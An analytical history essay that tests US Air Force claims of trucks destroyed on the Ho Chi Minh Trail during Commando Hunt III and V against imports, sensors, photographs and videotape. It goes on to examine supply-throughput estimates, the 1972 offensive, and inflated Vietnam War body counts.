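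Hanoi asked its allies for a record 5,000 to 6,000 trucks for the American fiscal year that began in July 1971. The size of the request supports the view that Commando Hunt V had done more damage than earlier campaigns. But it was only about a third of the number that crews claimed to have destroyed, and not all the requested trucks were for Laos.

Even this comparison may make the claims look more accurate than they were. Nalty points out that four-fifths of the trucks the Soviet Union supplied arrived at least six weeks before the invasion of March 1972, so Hanoi may have ordered many of them for the offensive, not to replace losses. A government with trucks in reserve might not replace every one it lost, but the full storage parks suggest that Hanoi was not running down its reserve.

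### Fires, explosions and videotape

The crews' own reports also cast doubt on their claims. In Commando Hunt III, they reported about 22,000 fires and secondary explosions from strikes on trucks, or 2.2 per claimed truck. In Commando Hunt V, they claimed more than twice as many trucks but reported only about 16,300 fires and explosions, or 0.8 per claimed truck. Even if no truck produced more than one, at least 4,600 of the trucks claimed in the later season neither burned nor exploded.

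The same people reported the trucks and the fires, so this check is not independent. It shows only that the meaning of a claimed truck changed from one season to the next. Gunship crews in Commando Hunt V could count a truck as destroyed without any fire under their rule, and gunfire may also start fewer fires than bombs do. At the earlier rate of 2.2 fires and explosions per truck, 16,300 would correspond to about 7,400 trucks. That is not far from the estimate of 6,000 net entries, but the agreement may be luck, since the rate could have changed for good reasons.

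Videotape was a more direct check on the gunships' claims. AC-130 crews tried to record the pictures from their night television cameras and infrared sensors so that interpreters on the ground could look for each reported hit. According to Nalty, the interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits.

An unverified hit was not necessarily a miss, because fires and exploding shells blinded the cameras. A truck that blew up could therefore be harder to confirm than one that only took a shell. The tapes are better evidence about hits than about kills, because a truck could be hit and still be repairable. Halving all AC-130 claims for Commando Hunt V would cut the season's total claims to about 14,600, still more than twice the estimate of net truck entries.

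### Why the true number is unknown

The checks measure different things. Photographs show only wrecks that stayed where a camera could see them. Net entries include all trucks that failed to come back, even those that crashed or drove on into Cambodia and stayed there. The import sum covers the whole country and every cause of loss.

Part of the gap also comes from counting disabled trucks as "destroyed." If a gunship disables a truck in December, mechanics repair it, and another gunship disables it in February, the two crews correctly report two hits. But only one truck entered Laos, and if it is repaired again, Hanoi doesn't have to replace it. The totals could therefore overstate the number of trucks lost even when every crew accurately described what it saw.

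The 559th Transportation Group, which ran the trail, was better placed than any American analyst to know how many trucks it lost. These comparisons do not use its records, which could raise or lower the estimate.

The independent checks were all imperfect, but they had different flaws. Unmonitored roads could distort the count of net truck entries without affecting the import figures, and poor trade data could distort the import figures without affecting the videotapes. The claimed kills could be right only if every check was far off, each for its own reasons. For Commando Hunt V, net entries and Hanoi's truck orders both point to losses of around 6,000 trucks. Neither figure is precise, but the real number was probably much closer to 6,000 than to the 16,000 claimed.

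The CIA's discount reduces the claims for Commando Hunt V to about 13,300 lost trucks, which does not close that gap. The ratio based on photographs is by far the largest in the table because photographs could miss many real wrecks.

| Claim | Check | Ratio of claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| Commando Hunt III: 4,747 kills sent for photography | 171 confirmed in photographs | 28 to 1 |
| Commando Hunt III: 9,982 destroyed or damaged | At most 2,100 net truck entries | 4.8 to 1 |
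| Commando Hunt III: 6,294 destroyed | At most 2,100 net truck entries | 3 to 1 |
| Commando Hunt V: 20,926 destroyed or damaged | About 6,000 net truck entries, with allowance | 3.5 to 1 |
| Commando Hunt V: 16,226 destroyed | About 6,000 net truck entries, with allowance | 2.7 to 1 |
| Commando Hunt V: 16,226 destroyed | 5,000 to 6,000 trucks requested from allies | 2.7 to 3.2 to 1 |
| Commando Hunt V: about 13,300 after the CIA discount | About 6,000 net truck entries, with allowance | 2.2 to 1 |
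| Commando Hunt V: AC-130 hits checked on videotape | No more than half verified | At least 2 to 1 |
| Laos and North Vietnam, 1965–71: 47,600 after the CIA discount | 23,400 to 30,400 losses implied by imports and fleet size | 1.6 to 2 to 1 |

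## Why were surviving trucks counted as destroyed?

AC-130 gunships made 61 percent of the claims in Commando Hunt V. From late 1970 until the campaign ended, their crews counted a truck as destroyed whenever they saw a 40mm shell hit it, even if they didn't see it burn, explode or stop. If the shell landed just short, they counted the truck as damaged.

Gunship crews counted trucks as destroyed under a much looser rule than the command's own definition. A Seventh Air Force regulation of February 1970 defined a destroyed truck as one that a strike had left unusable and beyond repair. Crews were to look for flames, a mass of twisted metal, or a direct bomb hit that left no truck visible. *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA* (Cole, 1971), an Air Force history written just after the campaign, gives the example of a Soviet-built truck full of rice. If a 40mm shell burst in the cargo bed, most of its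 force would probably go into the rice and the truck would only be damaged, but under the gunship rule the crew would report a kill.

No higher headquarters had ordered the rule for counting 40mm hits. It appeared while the gunship fleet was growing, and the Air Force's account of the year's operations in Laos calls its origin inexplicable. Only one AC-130 had carried 40mm guns in Commando Hunt III, so the way those hits were counted had mattered little. By March 1971, all twelve gunships carried them.

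Other units apparently kept a stricter standard. According to Nalty, Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that a truck "wasn't a kill" unless it blew up or burned. His own crews may well have followed that rule, but the AC-130s belonged to a fighter wing, and Seventh Air Force combined both units' trucks into one total.

### The incendiary shell

The crews based their rule on the estimated effects of a new 40mm shell, which had a thin liner of Misch metal, an alloy that ignites on impact. The Air Force estimated that a direct hit would destroy a truck and that fragments did considerable damage even when the shell missed by 10 to 30 feet. The rule defined a near miss as a shell "one mil low," meaning low by about a thousandth of the distance to the target. For a gunship firing from 12,000 feet away, that was a miss of about 12 feet.

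The 8th Tactical Fighter Wing, which flew the AC-130s, tried the new shell in combat from 21 January to 10 February 1971. Crews fired an average of 16 new shells for each truck they reported destroyed, compared with 51 standard ones. They also reported four to five times as many fires and explosions with the new shell. But the crews themselves decided which trucks to count as destroyed, so the number of shells fired per truck could not show whether a direct hit had actually destroyed a truck.

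The fires are better evidence. A later test in Florida found the new shell three times as effective as the standard shell at starting fires, although the standard shell did twice as much damage with fragments. But this is a poor argument for the rule, because if the new shell wrecked trucks by burning them, crews should have looked for a fire.

The rule that a direct hit counted as a kill also covered the standard shell. In April the Air Force stopped using the new shell because the guns had trouble ejecting its spent cases, but crews kept firing the standard one under the same rule.

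By then the Air Force had test results that contradicted the rule. On 5 March its Aeronautical Systems Division, which had developed the latest gunships, reported on firing tests with 40mm shells. It classed a truck as destroyed only if it burned or exploded. A truck that took a direct hit but did neither was classed as damaged, with a 90 percent chance of needing more than an hour's repair. If the shell fell less than ten feet short, the chance was 50 percent. The crews' rule stayed in force for another eight weeks, and in March alone they reported 3,339 trucks destroyed.

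### Eight trucks at Bien Hoa

On 28 April the commander of Seventh Air Force met his staff and several AC-130 crew members near Saigon. They concluded that the crews were reporting honestly but that the rule for counting trucks as destroyed was questionable. A new rule took effect on 1 May, the day after Commando Hunt V ended, too late to affect any claim in the campaign.

| What the crew saw | Rule in Commando Hunt V | Rule from 1 May 1971 |
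|---|---|---|
| Truck explodes or keeps burning | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Direct 40mm hit, no fire or explosion | Destroyed | Damaged |
| 40mm shell one mil low, no fire or explosion | Damaged | Not counted |
| Direct 20mm hit, no fire or explosion | Damaged | Damaged |

According to the Air Force's account of the year in Laos, a controlled test led to the change, but by Cole's dates the test came afterward, on 12 May. An AC-130 used the same tactics as on the trail to attack eight scrap American M-35 trucks on an Army firing range at Bien Hoa, near Saigon. Some had their engines running, and two carried fuel.

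The gunship hit every truck but one, and the two carrying fuel burned. Direct hits left anything from a repairable hole to extensive damage. Near misses did little except puncture tires, and the incendiary shell did no more harm to an empty truck than the standard shell did.

If all seven trucks took 40mm hits and only the two with fuel burned, the old rule would have counted all seven as destroyed, while the new rule would have counted two as destroyed and five as damaged. Seven trucks are too few to establish what share of hits on the trail destroyed a truck, and the published conclusions do not include how many shells struck each truck or how long repairs would have taken.

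Conditions at Bien Hoa probably made the shells look somewhat weaker than they were in Laos. The muddy ground would have smothered fragments from near misses, and the trucks' own tanks held diesel, which did not ignite even when the truck was burning. Many trucks on the trail ran on gasoline and may have caught fire more easily. But a gasoline truck that kept burning would have counted as destroyed under the new rule too, so this difference doesn't justify the old rule.

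Air Force accounts of the test disagree about whether a sustained fire destroys a truck. The evaluation that Cole reprints concludes that it will, while the account of the year in Laos says that even a sustained fire did not guarantee a total loss. The two accounts may define a loss differently. A burned truck may never drive again, but mechanics can still use its surviving parts to repair others.

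The test also showed that crews' procedures for reporting a target's position were accurate enough to place it within the frame of a night reconnaissance photograph. Wrong coordinates are therefore a less convincing explanation for the lack of wrecks in such photographs, at least for the gunships of 1971.

### The recount

Seventh Air Force estimated what the AC-130s would have reported if the new rule had applied all season. Replacing the AC-130s' original claims with that estimate gives new totals for all aircraft.

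| Commando Hunt V | As reported | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| AC-130s: destroyed | 10,112 | 4,595 |
| AC-130s: damaged | 2,629 | 6,137 |
| AC-130s: destroyed or damaged | 12,741 | 10,732 |
| All aircraft: destroyed | 16,226 | 10,709 |
| All aircraft: damaged | 4,700 | 8,208 |
| All aircraft: destroyed or damaged | 20,926 | 18,917 |

The new rule moved 5,517 trucks from "destroyed" to "damaged." These were 55 percent of the trucks that AC-130 crews had reported destroyed, and by the command's own estimate they had taken a direct hit without exploding or catching fire. The rule also stopped counting near misses, which removed 2,009 trucks from the original damaged total and left 620, presumably ones hit by 20mm shells. Adding the 5,517 gives the new damaged total of 6,137.

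The recount cut the campaign's total of destroyed trucks by a third, but it cut the combined total of trucks "destroyed or damaged" by less than a tenth, because trucks reclassified from destroyed to damaged still counted toward it. Nalty gives an even smaller reduction, about 1,500 trucks.

Seventh Air Force compared aircraft by the combined figure for trucks destroyed or damaged. Under the new rule, the AC-130s' combined figure would have fallen from 9.7 trucks per sortie to 8.2, still far ahead of any other aircraft. Their figure for destroyed trucks alone would have fallen from 7.7 to 3.5.

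The command printed the estimate in its campaign report but did not revise the official totals. By those totals, crews destroyed 2.5 times as many trucks as in Commando Hunt III, when the final count was 6,428. The recount lowers that ratio to 1.7.

That comparison is fair only if crews in the earlier season generally looked for fires or explosions. The crew of Surprise Package, the experimental AC-130 that carried 40mm guns that season, seems to have usually seen them, reporting 604 trucks destroyed and 1,139 fires and explosions, or 1.9 per destroyed truck. For the whole AC-130 fleet, the ratio was 1.4 in January and February 1971 and only 0.7 in March.

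The incendiary shell should have raised that ratio, but at least 1,044 of the 3,339 trucks reported destroyed in March neither burned nor exploded.

In Commando Hunt V, crews had reported 85 percent of the trucks they attacked as destroyed or damaged. Under the new rule, which excluded near misses, that share should have dropped to about 72 percent. But Cole writes that on 31 May General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, reported no substantial decline. The number of trucks destroyed or damaged per sortie did fall, even after allowing for the weather and the lighter traffic of the rainy season.

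Crews may have kept firing at each truck until they scored a direct hit, which would have left them time to attack fewer trucks. They may also have become more willing to count a near miss as a hit. One month of light traffic is too little evidence to tell which happened.

### What the rule leaves unexplained

The recount still leaves 10,709 trucks counted as destroyed, against an estimate of about 6,000 net truck entries. The 40mm rule accounts for 5,517 of the roughly 10,200 trucks in the original gap, a little over half, but not for the other 4,700.

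Part of the remaining overcount comes from the word "destroyed," which meant only that a crew had seen what the rule required. Mechanics could repair some of those trucks or use them for parts, so a crew could follow even the new rule exactly and still report more losses than North Vietnam suffered.

Salvage alone could not easily explain the gap. Mechanics would have had to repair 44 percent of the 10,709 trucks counted as destroyed, which is a lot given that most had burned or exploded. Some of the 8,208 damaged trucks must also have been beyond repair, which would add to the losses. The CIA's discount allows for both effects. Applied to the recount, it gives about 10,100 losses, still 1.7 times the estimate of net entries.

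Derelict trucks probably explain little of the overcount. Under the old rule, a crew that shelled one could report another truck destroyed, and the Air Force found some indications that this had happened. But most attacks were on moving trucks. According to AC-130 squadron figures that Cole reproduces, crews first found about 60 percent of their trucks with Black Crow, a sensor that picked up the electrical noise of running engines. They found another 29 percent with infrared sensors, which detected warm vehicles more easily. They first saw only 11 percent on a night scope or television screen, where a derelict could look like a parked truck.

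After finding a running truck, crews nearly always switched to infrared, a night scope or television to aim, and could still mistakenly aim at a wreck beside the road. But a burned-out truck has little left to burn, so the new rule would already have removed most wrecks from the "destroyed" count. Those wrecks are among the 5,517 trucks that the rule explains and cannot also account for much of the remaining 4,700.

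The flashes that spoiled the videotapes also made it harder for crews to judge their own fire, because they had to tell a hit from a miss of 12 feet on a screen whitened by a bursting shell. Under the new rule, mistaking a miss for a hit added a damaged truck rather than a destroyed one. Mistaking burning Misch metal on the road for a burning truck would have been a more serious error. The old rule had not required a fire to last, so if the recount relied on the fires crews had logged, its figure of 4,595 may still be too high.

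Aircraft other than the AC-130s are a larger problem. They claimed 6,114 trucks destroyed, which alone exceeds the estimate of 6,000 net entries. The recount did not change those claims, and the Bien Hoa test had not covered these aircraft.

Crews of the B-57G, a jet bomber refitted for night attack, reported more than 1,900 trucks destroyed or damaged, and listed fewer than 100 of those as only damaged. The bomber carried incendiary and laser-guided bombs, which were much more destructive than a 40mm shell, so a high share of destroyed trucks is believable. But a ratio of about 19 destroyed trucks to one damaged suggests that crews either missed lesser damage or were too quick to call a truck destroyed.

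Repeated hits on the same trucks may explain much of the remaining discrepancy. If the trail's fleet at the start of the season was about the size estimated at the end, 3,375 trucks, and about 6,000 more arrived, then some 9,400 trucks were in Laos at some point that season. The recount's 18,917 trucks destroyed or damaged would mean an average of two hits on each, which is possible over nearly seven months. But the 10,709 it counted as destroyed would be more than all the trucks that had been there, and thousands were still driving when the campaign ended.

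## Did the estimates of supplies getting through hold up?

Commanders could admit that the truck claims were too high and still argue that the campaign had worked, as long as the tonnage leaving Laos for South Vietnam was small compared with the tonnage entering Laos.

### How analysts estimated throughput

Analysts started with the number of trucks that sensor strings detected near the exits from Laos, subtracted those that aircrews reported destroyed between the strings and the border, and added a nominal figure for supplies moving by river. Aircrews and watch teams also reported traffic, but the analysts relied almost entirely on the sensors, which worked in any weather.

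Suppose 2,000 tons enter Laos and 200 trucks, each carrying four tons, later drive toward the border. Half take roads without sensors. Beyond the sensors, crews report destroying 40 trucks but actually destroy 15. Boats carry another 60 tons, but the analysts allow for only two tons.

| | Analysts' estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks heading for the border | 100 | 200 |
| Trucks destroyed beyond the sensors | 40 | 15 |
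| Trucks getting through | 60 | 185 |
| Tons by truck | 240 | 740 |
| Tons by river | 2 | 60 |
| Total throughput | 242 tons | 800 tons |
| Share of the 2,000 tons that entered | 12 percent | 40 percent |

The estimate drops by four tons for every truck the sensors miss and for every false kill. The campaign would therefore seem to be doing better if crews exaggerated their kills more or drivers found more roads without sensors.

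Other errors raised the estimated share of supplies getting through. Counting a truck twice increased estimated throughput, and missing trucks at the passes lowered estimated input. In the example, also missing half the incoming trucks would cut estimated input to 1,000 tons and raise the estimated share to 24 percent, still well below the true 40 percent.

### From an eighth to a quarter

For Commando Hunt V, Seventh Air Force estimated that 60,518 tons entered Laos between October 1970 and April 1971 and that 7,070 tons got through, or 11.7 percent. (Nalty prints the input as 60,158, apparently a transposition.)

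The official count made the campaign look more effective than it was because it ended before many supplies had finished the weeks-long trip across Laos. In *An Econometric Study of Aerial Interdiction in Southern Laos*, Gilster, Duckworth and Hildebrandt (1977) found that the amount getting through in any week of that season most closely matched the amount that had entered six weeks earlier. Much of what entered in late March would therefore have left after the count stopped. By the end of June, the estimate of supplies getting through had risen to about 9,500 tons out of 68,000, or 14 percent.

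Even so, 14 percent was far below the previous year's figure. Analysts had estimated that nearly 21,000 of just under 64,000 tons, about a third, got through from November 1969 through June 1970. The crossing had also taken only about three weeks that season, and Gilster and his colleagues read the longer crossing the next year as a sign that American forces were disrupting the enemy's plans.

Later estimates were higher. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that throughput for the year ending in October 1971, plus stockpiles in southern Laos meant for later delivery, equaled about a quarter of input. Some years later, General Momyer also thought that about a quarter of the supplies had reached the troops in South Vietnam. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the Chiefs counted supplies still in Laos.

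### The missing 53,000 tons

Seventh Air Force estimated that about 53,400 more tons of supplies entered Laos than left it. Bombs destroyed some of this, but soldiers and laborers on the trail consumed some, and some stayed in storage or left undetected.

The people on the trail could have consumed a large amount of supplies themselves. Gilster's *Air War in SE Asia* gives an estimate of 40,000 to 50,000 people operating and defending the trail. If 45,000 people each ate two pounds of food a day for 200 days, they would have eaten 9,000 tons, more than the total estimated throughput. Some of their food may have come from Laos. Without the bombing, Hanoi would have needed fewer people on the trail, but it would still have had to feed the drivers.

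There was also evidence of supplies in storage. Analysts at Pacific Air Forces compared the trucks entering and leaving the area around Chavane, about 25 miles from the South Vietnamese border, and found that about 5,000 more tons had gone in than come out. The North Vietnamese could have used some of it, and bombs could have destroyed some. If all of it was being stored for the next dry season, the share of the season's input that eventually got through would rise from 11.7 to about 20 percent.

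The bombing of Ban Bac, a storage area nearly 50 miles northwest of Chavane, also cast doubt on the estimates. In late December 1970 and the first week of January, crews reported more than 10,000 secondary explosions and fires there. The raids were a success for the campaign because the supplies they destroyed never reached the South. But so much ammunition so far south, so early in the season, was hard to reconcile with the trickle of supplies that the sensors were detecting at the exits.

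River traffic was the most obvious gap in the estimates. In February 1971 the American command in Vietnam reported that sensors on Route 110A, where it measured truck traffic into Cambodia, had detected only 11 vehicles to date. It suspected that boats were carrying the goods down the Kong River to the border, where oxcarts and bicycles could take over. The North Vietnamese had hundreds of boats, and Nalty describes aerial photographs from as early as 1967 of fuel drums floating down the Kong between stone dikes that kept them in deep water. Yet river traffic made up less than 1 percent of reported throughput, or under 71 tons for the season, fewer than 18 truckloads.

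South Vietnam's Lam Son 719 raid also destroyed supplies, but nobody knew how much. According to Project CHECO, South Vietnam's Joint General Staff told its president that the raid had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of ammunition. That was more than the 160,000 tons of supplies of all kinds that analysts thought had entered Laos during Commando Hunt I, III and V combined. American sources put the loss at roughly 20,000 tons. If they were right, the raid accounted for more than a third of the missing tonnage, and the bombing of the trail accounted for correspondingly less.

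Analysts could also estimate destroyed tonnage directly by multiplying reported trucks, fires and explosions by standard factors. In October 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked the CIA how many tons the campaign in southern Laos had stopped. In *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), the CIA declined to give a total for the air strikes. It said that pilots' reports had wide margins of error, and that converting them into tons relied on questionable assumptions and produced results that conflicted with other intelligence. The agency judged that the bombing had destroyed little during that year's rains, based partly on reports from the trail's own area commands that showed only about 22 tons a day moving in June and 7 in July.

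### Truck claims against supply estimates

Seventh Air Force defended its truck claims by arguing that the sensors had missed much of the traffic, but this put its own supply estimates in doubt. For net truck entries in Commando Hunt V to match the number of trucks that crews reported destroyed, real traffic would have had to be 3.6 times what the sensors detected. Applying the same correction at the exits would raise throughput from 7,070 tons to about 25,500, more than analysts had reported for the previous season. The share getting through would still be 11.7 percent, since input would rise as well, but an army's ability to fight depends on the tonnage it receives, not the share.

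If the sensors were right, throughput was low, but crews could not have destroyed nearly as many trucks as they claimed. Even if North Vietnam had lost all of the roughly 6,000 trucks that analysts estimated as net entries, each carrying four tons, it would have lost 24,000 tons of supplies, less than half of the missing 53,400.

Both of Seventh Air Force's figures could have been right only if the sensors had missed most trucks at the passes and very few at the exits. The opposite was more likely, because mountains limited where the North Vietnamese could build roads near the passes, and they had more choice near the exits. Colonel Mathews, a former commander of Task Force Alpha, said that by the last dry season the roads had spread so far that covering every exit was virtually impossible.

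Gilster and his colleagues nevertheless found what they considered support for the truck claims. They subtracted each week's throughput from the input about six weeks earlier and called the difference the reduction in throughput. Its correlation with the number of trucks that crews reported destroyed or damaged was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

A high correlation cannot show that the claims were the right size. If crews had consistently reported three trucks for every one they hit, the correlation would have been the same. The reduction also depended mostly on input, which averaged 512 truckloads a week, while throughput averaged 76. When more supplies entered Laos, there were more trucks to shoot at, and crews would probably have reported more hits whether or not their reports were accurate. False kills beyond the exit sensors automatically lowered the throughput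 estimate, which would also have strengthened the correlation.

The study also assumed that the North Vietnamese built up no permanent stockpiles in Laos. If the unaccounted tonnage at Chavane was a stockpile, the calculation counted stored supplies as supplies stopped by the bombing.

### Did the bombing limit the war?

The campaign could have mattered even if the tonnage estimates were wrong. Air Force studies generally argued that interdiction helped limit the fighting in the South. A study that the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored after Commando Hunt III concluded that it did not. According to that study, the traffic figures showed that enough supplies reached South Vietnam to support more fighting than the enemy chose to do, and the supply system had spare capacity. About 85 percent of enemy supplies came from sources the bombing did not touch, and other constraints, such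 as casualties, were what limited the fighting. The Soviet Union and its allies paid most of the cost of replacing what the bombs destroyed.

The Joint Chiefs replied that North Vietnam did not behave as if it had more capacity than it needed. If it had, they argued, it would have had no reason to keep expanding the trail, and it would have sent its troops more food, medicine and firepower. They also thought that destroying ammunition on the road, rather than facing it on the battlefield, would save lives and money.

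The Chiefs' question was good, but a government preparing a large offensive for a later year would also have expanded its roads and held back its troops. Errors in the throughput estimates do not weaken the study's first argument, since if the estimates were too low, even more supplies had arrived. Its 85 percent figure soon went out of date, however, because a coup in Cambodia in March 1970 closed the port of Sihanoukville to communist supplies and made the trail far more important.

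There is better evidence that bombing delayed supplies. Early in January 1971, a missile threat kept B-52s away from the busiest roads near Ban Karai Pass for about two weeks, and the North Vietnamese rushed large amounts of supplies through. Traffic also surged during other pauses in the B-52 raids. But slightly more supplies entered that season than the year before, and Pentagon systems analysts found that bombing the entry roads had not significantly reduced the amount.

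Nalty reports two informed estimates that were much less favorable than Seventh Air Force's. Thomas Thayer, whose office analyzed the war for the Secretary of Defense, thought that more than two-thirds of the supplies that started down the trail reached the battlefield. He believed that air strikes probably imposed a ceiling on the fighting, "but it was pretty high," because the enemy needed so little. Major General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's logistics.

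| Source of estimate | Period | Share of supplies getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force | October 1970 to April 1971 | 11.7 percent |
| Seventh Air Force | October 1970 to June 1971 | About 14 percent |
| Joint Chiefs | Year ending October 1971 | About 25 percent, including stockpiles in Laos |
| Momyer | 1970–71 dry season | About 25 percent |
| Thayer | The trail campaign in general | More than 67 percent |
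| Keegan | 1968–69 | 85 to 90 percent, by implication |

The estimates cover different periods, and Keegan may have counted delays as well as losses, but these differences are too small to explain a range from about 12 to 90 percent.

Momyer also considered the lack of a major attack in the spring of 1971, when American troops were leaving, conclusive proof that interdiction had worked. A Defense Department review group thought that shortages might have forced North Vietnam to avoid battle, or that Hanoi might have had plenty of supplies and been waiting for the Americans to go.

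### The offensive of March 1972

After Commando Hunt V, the Joint Chiefs judged that North Vietnam could continue a protracted war almost indefinitely but had only a marginal ability to mount offensives. They did not think it could sustain simultaneous offensives in Cambodia and the northern regions of South Vietnam. *Assessment of Military Situation in Indochina*, an official paper written before the 1972 offensive, left open whether Hanoi would solve its supply problems that year. The planners of Commando Hunt VII expected about as much fighting as the year before.

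On 30 March 1972, North Vietnamese divisions crossed the demilitarized zone into South Vietnam. Within days, other columns led by tanks advanced on Kontum and An Loc from bases along the borders with Laos and Cambodia. In the five months before the offensive, analysts had estimated that an average of 16 percent of the supplies sent were getting through.

General Lucius Clay, who had led Seventh Air Force during Commando Hunt V and now headed Pacific Air Forces, asked how the sensors had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. On 20 May his analyst C. V. Sturdevant told him that everyone now recognized "that our estimates were in error." Sturdevant blamed the assumption that the sensors covered the whole network, rather than the sensors themselves, which covered only the roads the Americans knew about. Many more sensors might have detected the buildup if reconnaissance had first found most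 of the roads, but he thought the loss of life and the expense would have been prohibitive.

One sensor result seems to favor the campaign. In April, after most aircraft had left the trail for the battlefield, estimated throughput rose to 50 percent of input. Some of that increase was probably real, since drivers no longer had to hide from gunships. But the formula may have caused part of it. With few aircraft hunting trucks near the exits, analysts had few kills to subtract, so the estimate would have risen even if the same number of trucks had got through. The data were also patchy.

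The offensive proved that enough supplies had reached the South for a large attack, but not that interdiction had achieved nothing. General Slay thought the enemy had moved most of the supplies during Commando Hunt VII and could have mounted a much better campaign without the bombing. Nalty points out that if Hanoi had instead stockpiled them before then, the earlier campaigns had failed to stop the buildup.

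Gilster went further than Slay. He argued, in an analysis that Nalty summarizes, that throughput had fallen sharply after Commando Hunt III. He inferred that Hanoi may have attacked in March 1972 because its stocks in the South would soon be too low to fight with. He also suggested that the bombing had disrupted distribution, leaving units short of supplies at decisive moments.

This is possible, but it relies on the throughput figures that Sturdevant had disowned. It also makes the campaign hard to judge by events, because both a quiet year and a major offensive would count as signs of success. North Vietnam's total imports nearly tripled in 1971, which fits long preparation for an attack better than a hurried decision to use up dwindling stocks.

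Gilster recognized that the effect of interdiction is nearly impossible to judge without knowing what the enemy intended. For comparison, he used Operation Strangle, the Allied air campaign of 1944 against German supply lines in Italy, because the German quartermaster's records survived. During two months of bombing, the German army's stock of ammunition rose from 32,750 to 37,450 metric tons, and its fuel fell only slightly. Both dropped once the Allied ground offensive forced the Germans to fight, but they never ran short overall. The bombing helped the Allies greatly by making it hard for the Germans to move troops and supplies to the right place in time, but the supply totals did not show this.

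## Did the body count and the hamlet ratings go wrong in the same way?

Almost no American could inspect the trucks that aircrews reported destroyed on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. In South Vietnam, soldiers saw many of the bodies they counted up close, and American advisers lived in the districts whose hamlets they rated. If distance from the target had been the main cause of the inflated truck claims, the body count and the hamlet ratings should have been much more accurate than those claims.

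### Who counted as an enemy body

General William Westmoreland, who led the American command in Vietnam until 1968, relied on the body count because he was trying to wear the enemy down. He hoped to reach a "crossover point," at which communist forces would lose men faster than they could replace them.

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis 2009) gives the 1966 version of the command's rule for the body count, which required units to report only bodies that someone had actually counted, not probable kills. The count was to include males of fighting age, and anyone else only if they were known to have carried arms.

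The definition did not require a man to have had a weapon, so a thirty-year-old farmer killed by a shell in his rice field met it as fully as a fighter for the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. A soldier who followed the rule exactly would count him, just as a gunship crew following its own rule would report a repairable truck as destroyed. Many units used an even looser rule. Philip Caputo, a Marine lieutenant, remembered it as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC."

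Estimated deaths got into the body count even though the rule excluded them. After a fight at Lo Khe in March 1966, the 1st Infantry Division reported 199 Viet Cong killed and about 300 more that observers estimated from the air. Its report kept the two figures apart, but Daddis finds that the command's reporting system sometimes merged such figures. Artillery and napalm often made an exact count impossible. An officer in charge of counting the dead after one barrage found limbs and heads scattered over a wide area. Units could sometimes count canteens instead of bodies.

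Enemy casualty figures also increased between the field and Saigon. When the siege of the Pleiku Special Forces camp ended in late 1965, its commander, Major Charles Beckwith, refused to give a figure until his men had gone outside the camp's perimeter. By the time he reported forty enemy casualties, officials in Saigon had already announced five times as many.

The command then added losses that nobody had seen. According to the historian Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, it assumed that for every 100 known dead, another 28 men had died of wounds after leaving the battlefield or were permanently disabled, and by 1967 it had raised that number to 35. Some allowance was reasonable, since badly wounded men do die later. But the command applied the percentage to false reports as well as true ones, so a unit that invented 100 bodies in 1967 added 135 men to the enemy's estimated losses.

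### Pressure to report more

The officers who reviewed the gunship claims in 1971 concluded that the crews were honest and the rule was at fault. Many infantry officers, by contrast, knew that their own body counts were false. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and later commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled callers on the radio asking for his body count after a battle. When he said he didn't know it, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them.

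The demand for high body counts came from the top. In October 1966 McNamara visited a division and made clear that he was displeased its body count was lower than another's. Analysts in his own Systems Analysis office saw that the figures rose because nobody punished an officer for claiming too many dead, while a low claim could lead to questions about why he had lost so many Americans for so few enemy killed.

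Short tours made this worse. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, points out that Army officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months. Winning over a village took far longer. The body count was the one figure a commander could reliably raise before his next evaluation. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts that Kinnard, an Army officer who served two tours in Vietnam, overheard a colonel remark that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general with the colonel replied that brigade commanders weren't, apparently threatening to replace him.

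The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest among its platoons. Each "possible" enemy body earned ten points, a captured machine gun or other crew-served weapon 100, and a captured radio 200. Each American death subtracted 500 points, so a platoon that lost one man needed fifty bodies to make up the points. The contest rewarded possible kills, which the command's rule did not allow units to report. But it also gave twenty times as many points for a captured radio, which a platoon could not easily invent.

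Pressure varied from one general to another. According to HistoryNet, General Frederick Weyand, who also commanded the 25th Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know its body count and didn't much care. The contest may date from another commander's time. Young officers who took part in the Army's 1970 *Study on Military Professionalism* described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies. Their most common response, according to Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, was "Nobody out there believes the body count."

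### What the generals said afterward

Kinnard retired as a brigadier general in 1970 and became a professor of political science. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Jones (2026), reviewing the resulting book for the Army War College, reports that 64 percent replied, or about 111 men. Of these, 61 percent chose the answer that body counts were "often inflated," and 55 percent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, a "misleading device to estimate progress."

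About 68 of the 111 generals who replied to Kinnard, or 61 percent, said the body counts were often inflated. Even if every general who didn't reply thought the counts fair, those 68 would still be 39 percent of the generals he wrote to. The respondents had commanded the units that produced the figures, and their answer is more believable because it reflected badly on their own service. One of them wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to keep their commands, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

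The answer doesn't show how large the error was, because a count can be inflated often but only slightly. Kinnard later overstated his data when he told the *Washington Post* that 61 percent had called the count "grossly exaggerated."

### Could the total have been about right?

The Systems Analysis office tried to measure the error, and its estimates of enemy killed were 29 percent lower than the command's for 1966 and 34 percent lower for 1967. The analysts could not tell how much of the difference came from false reports, counting civilians or counting the same body twice. Soldiers rarely marked the corpses they had counted, so a second patrol could easily count them again.

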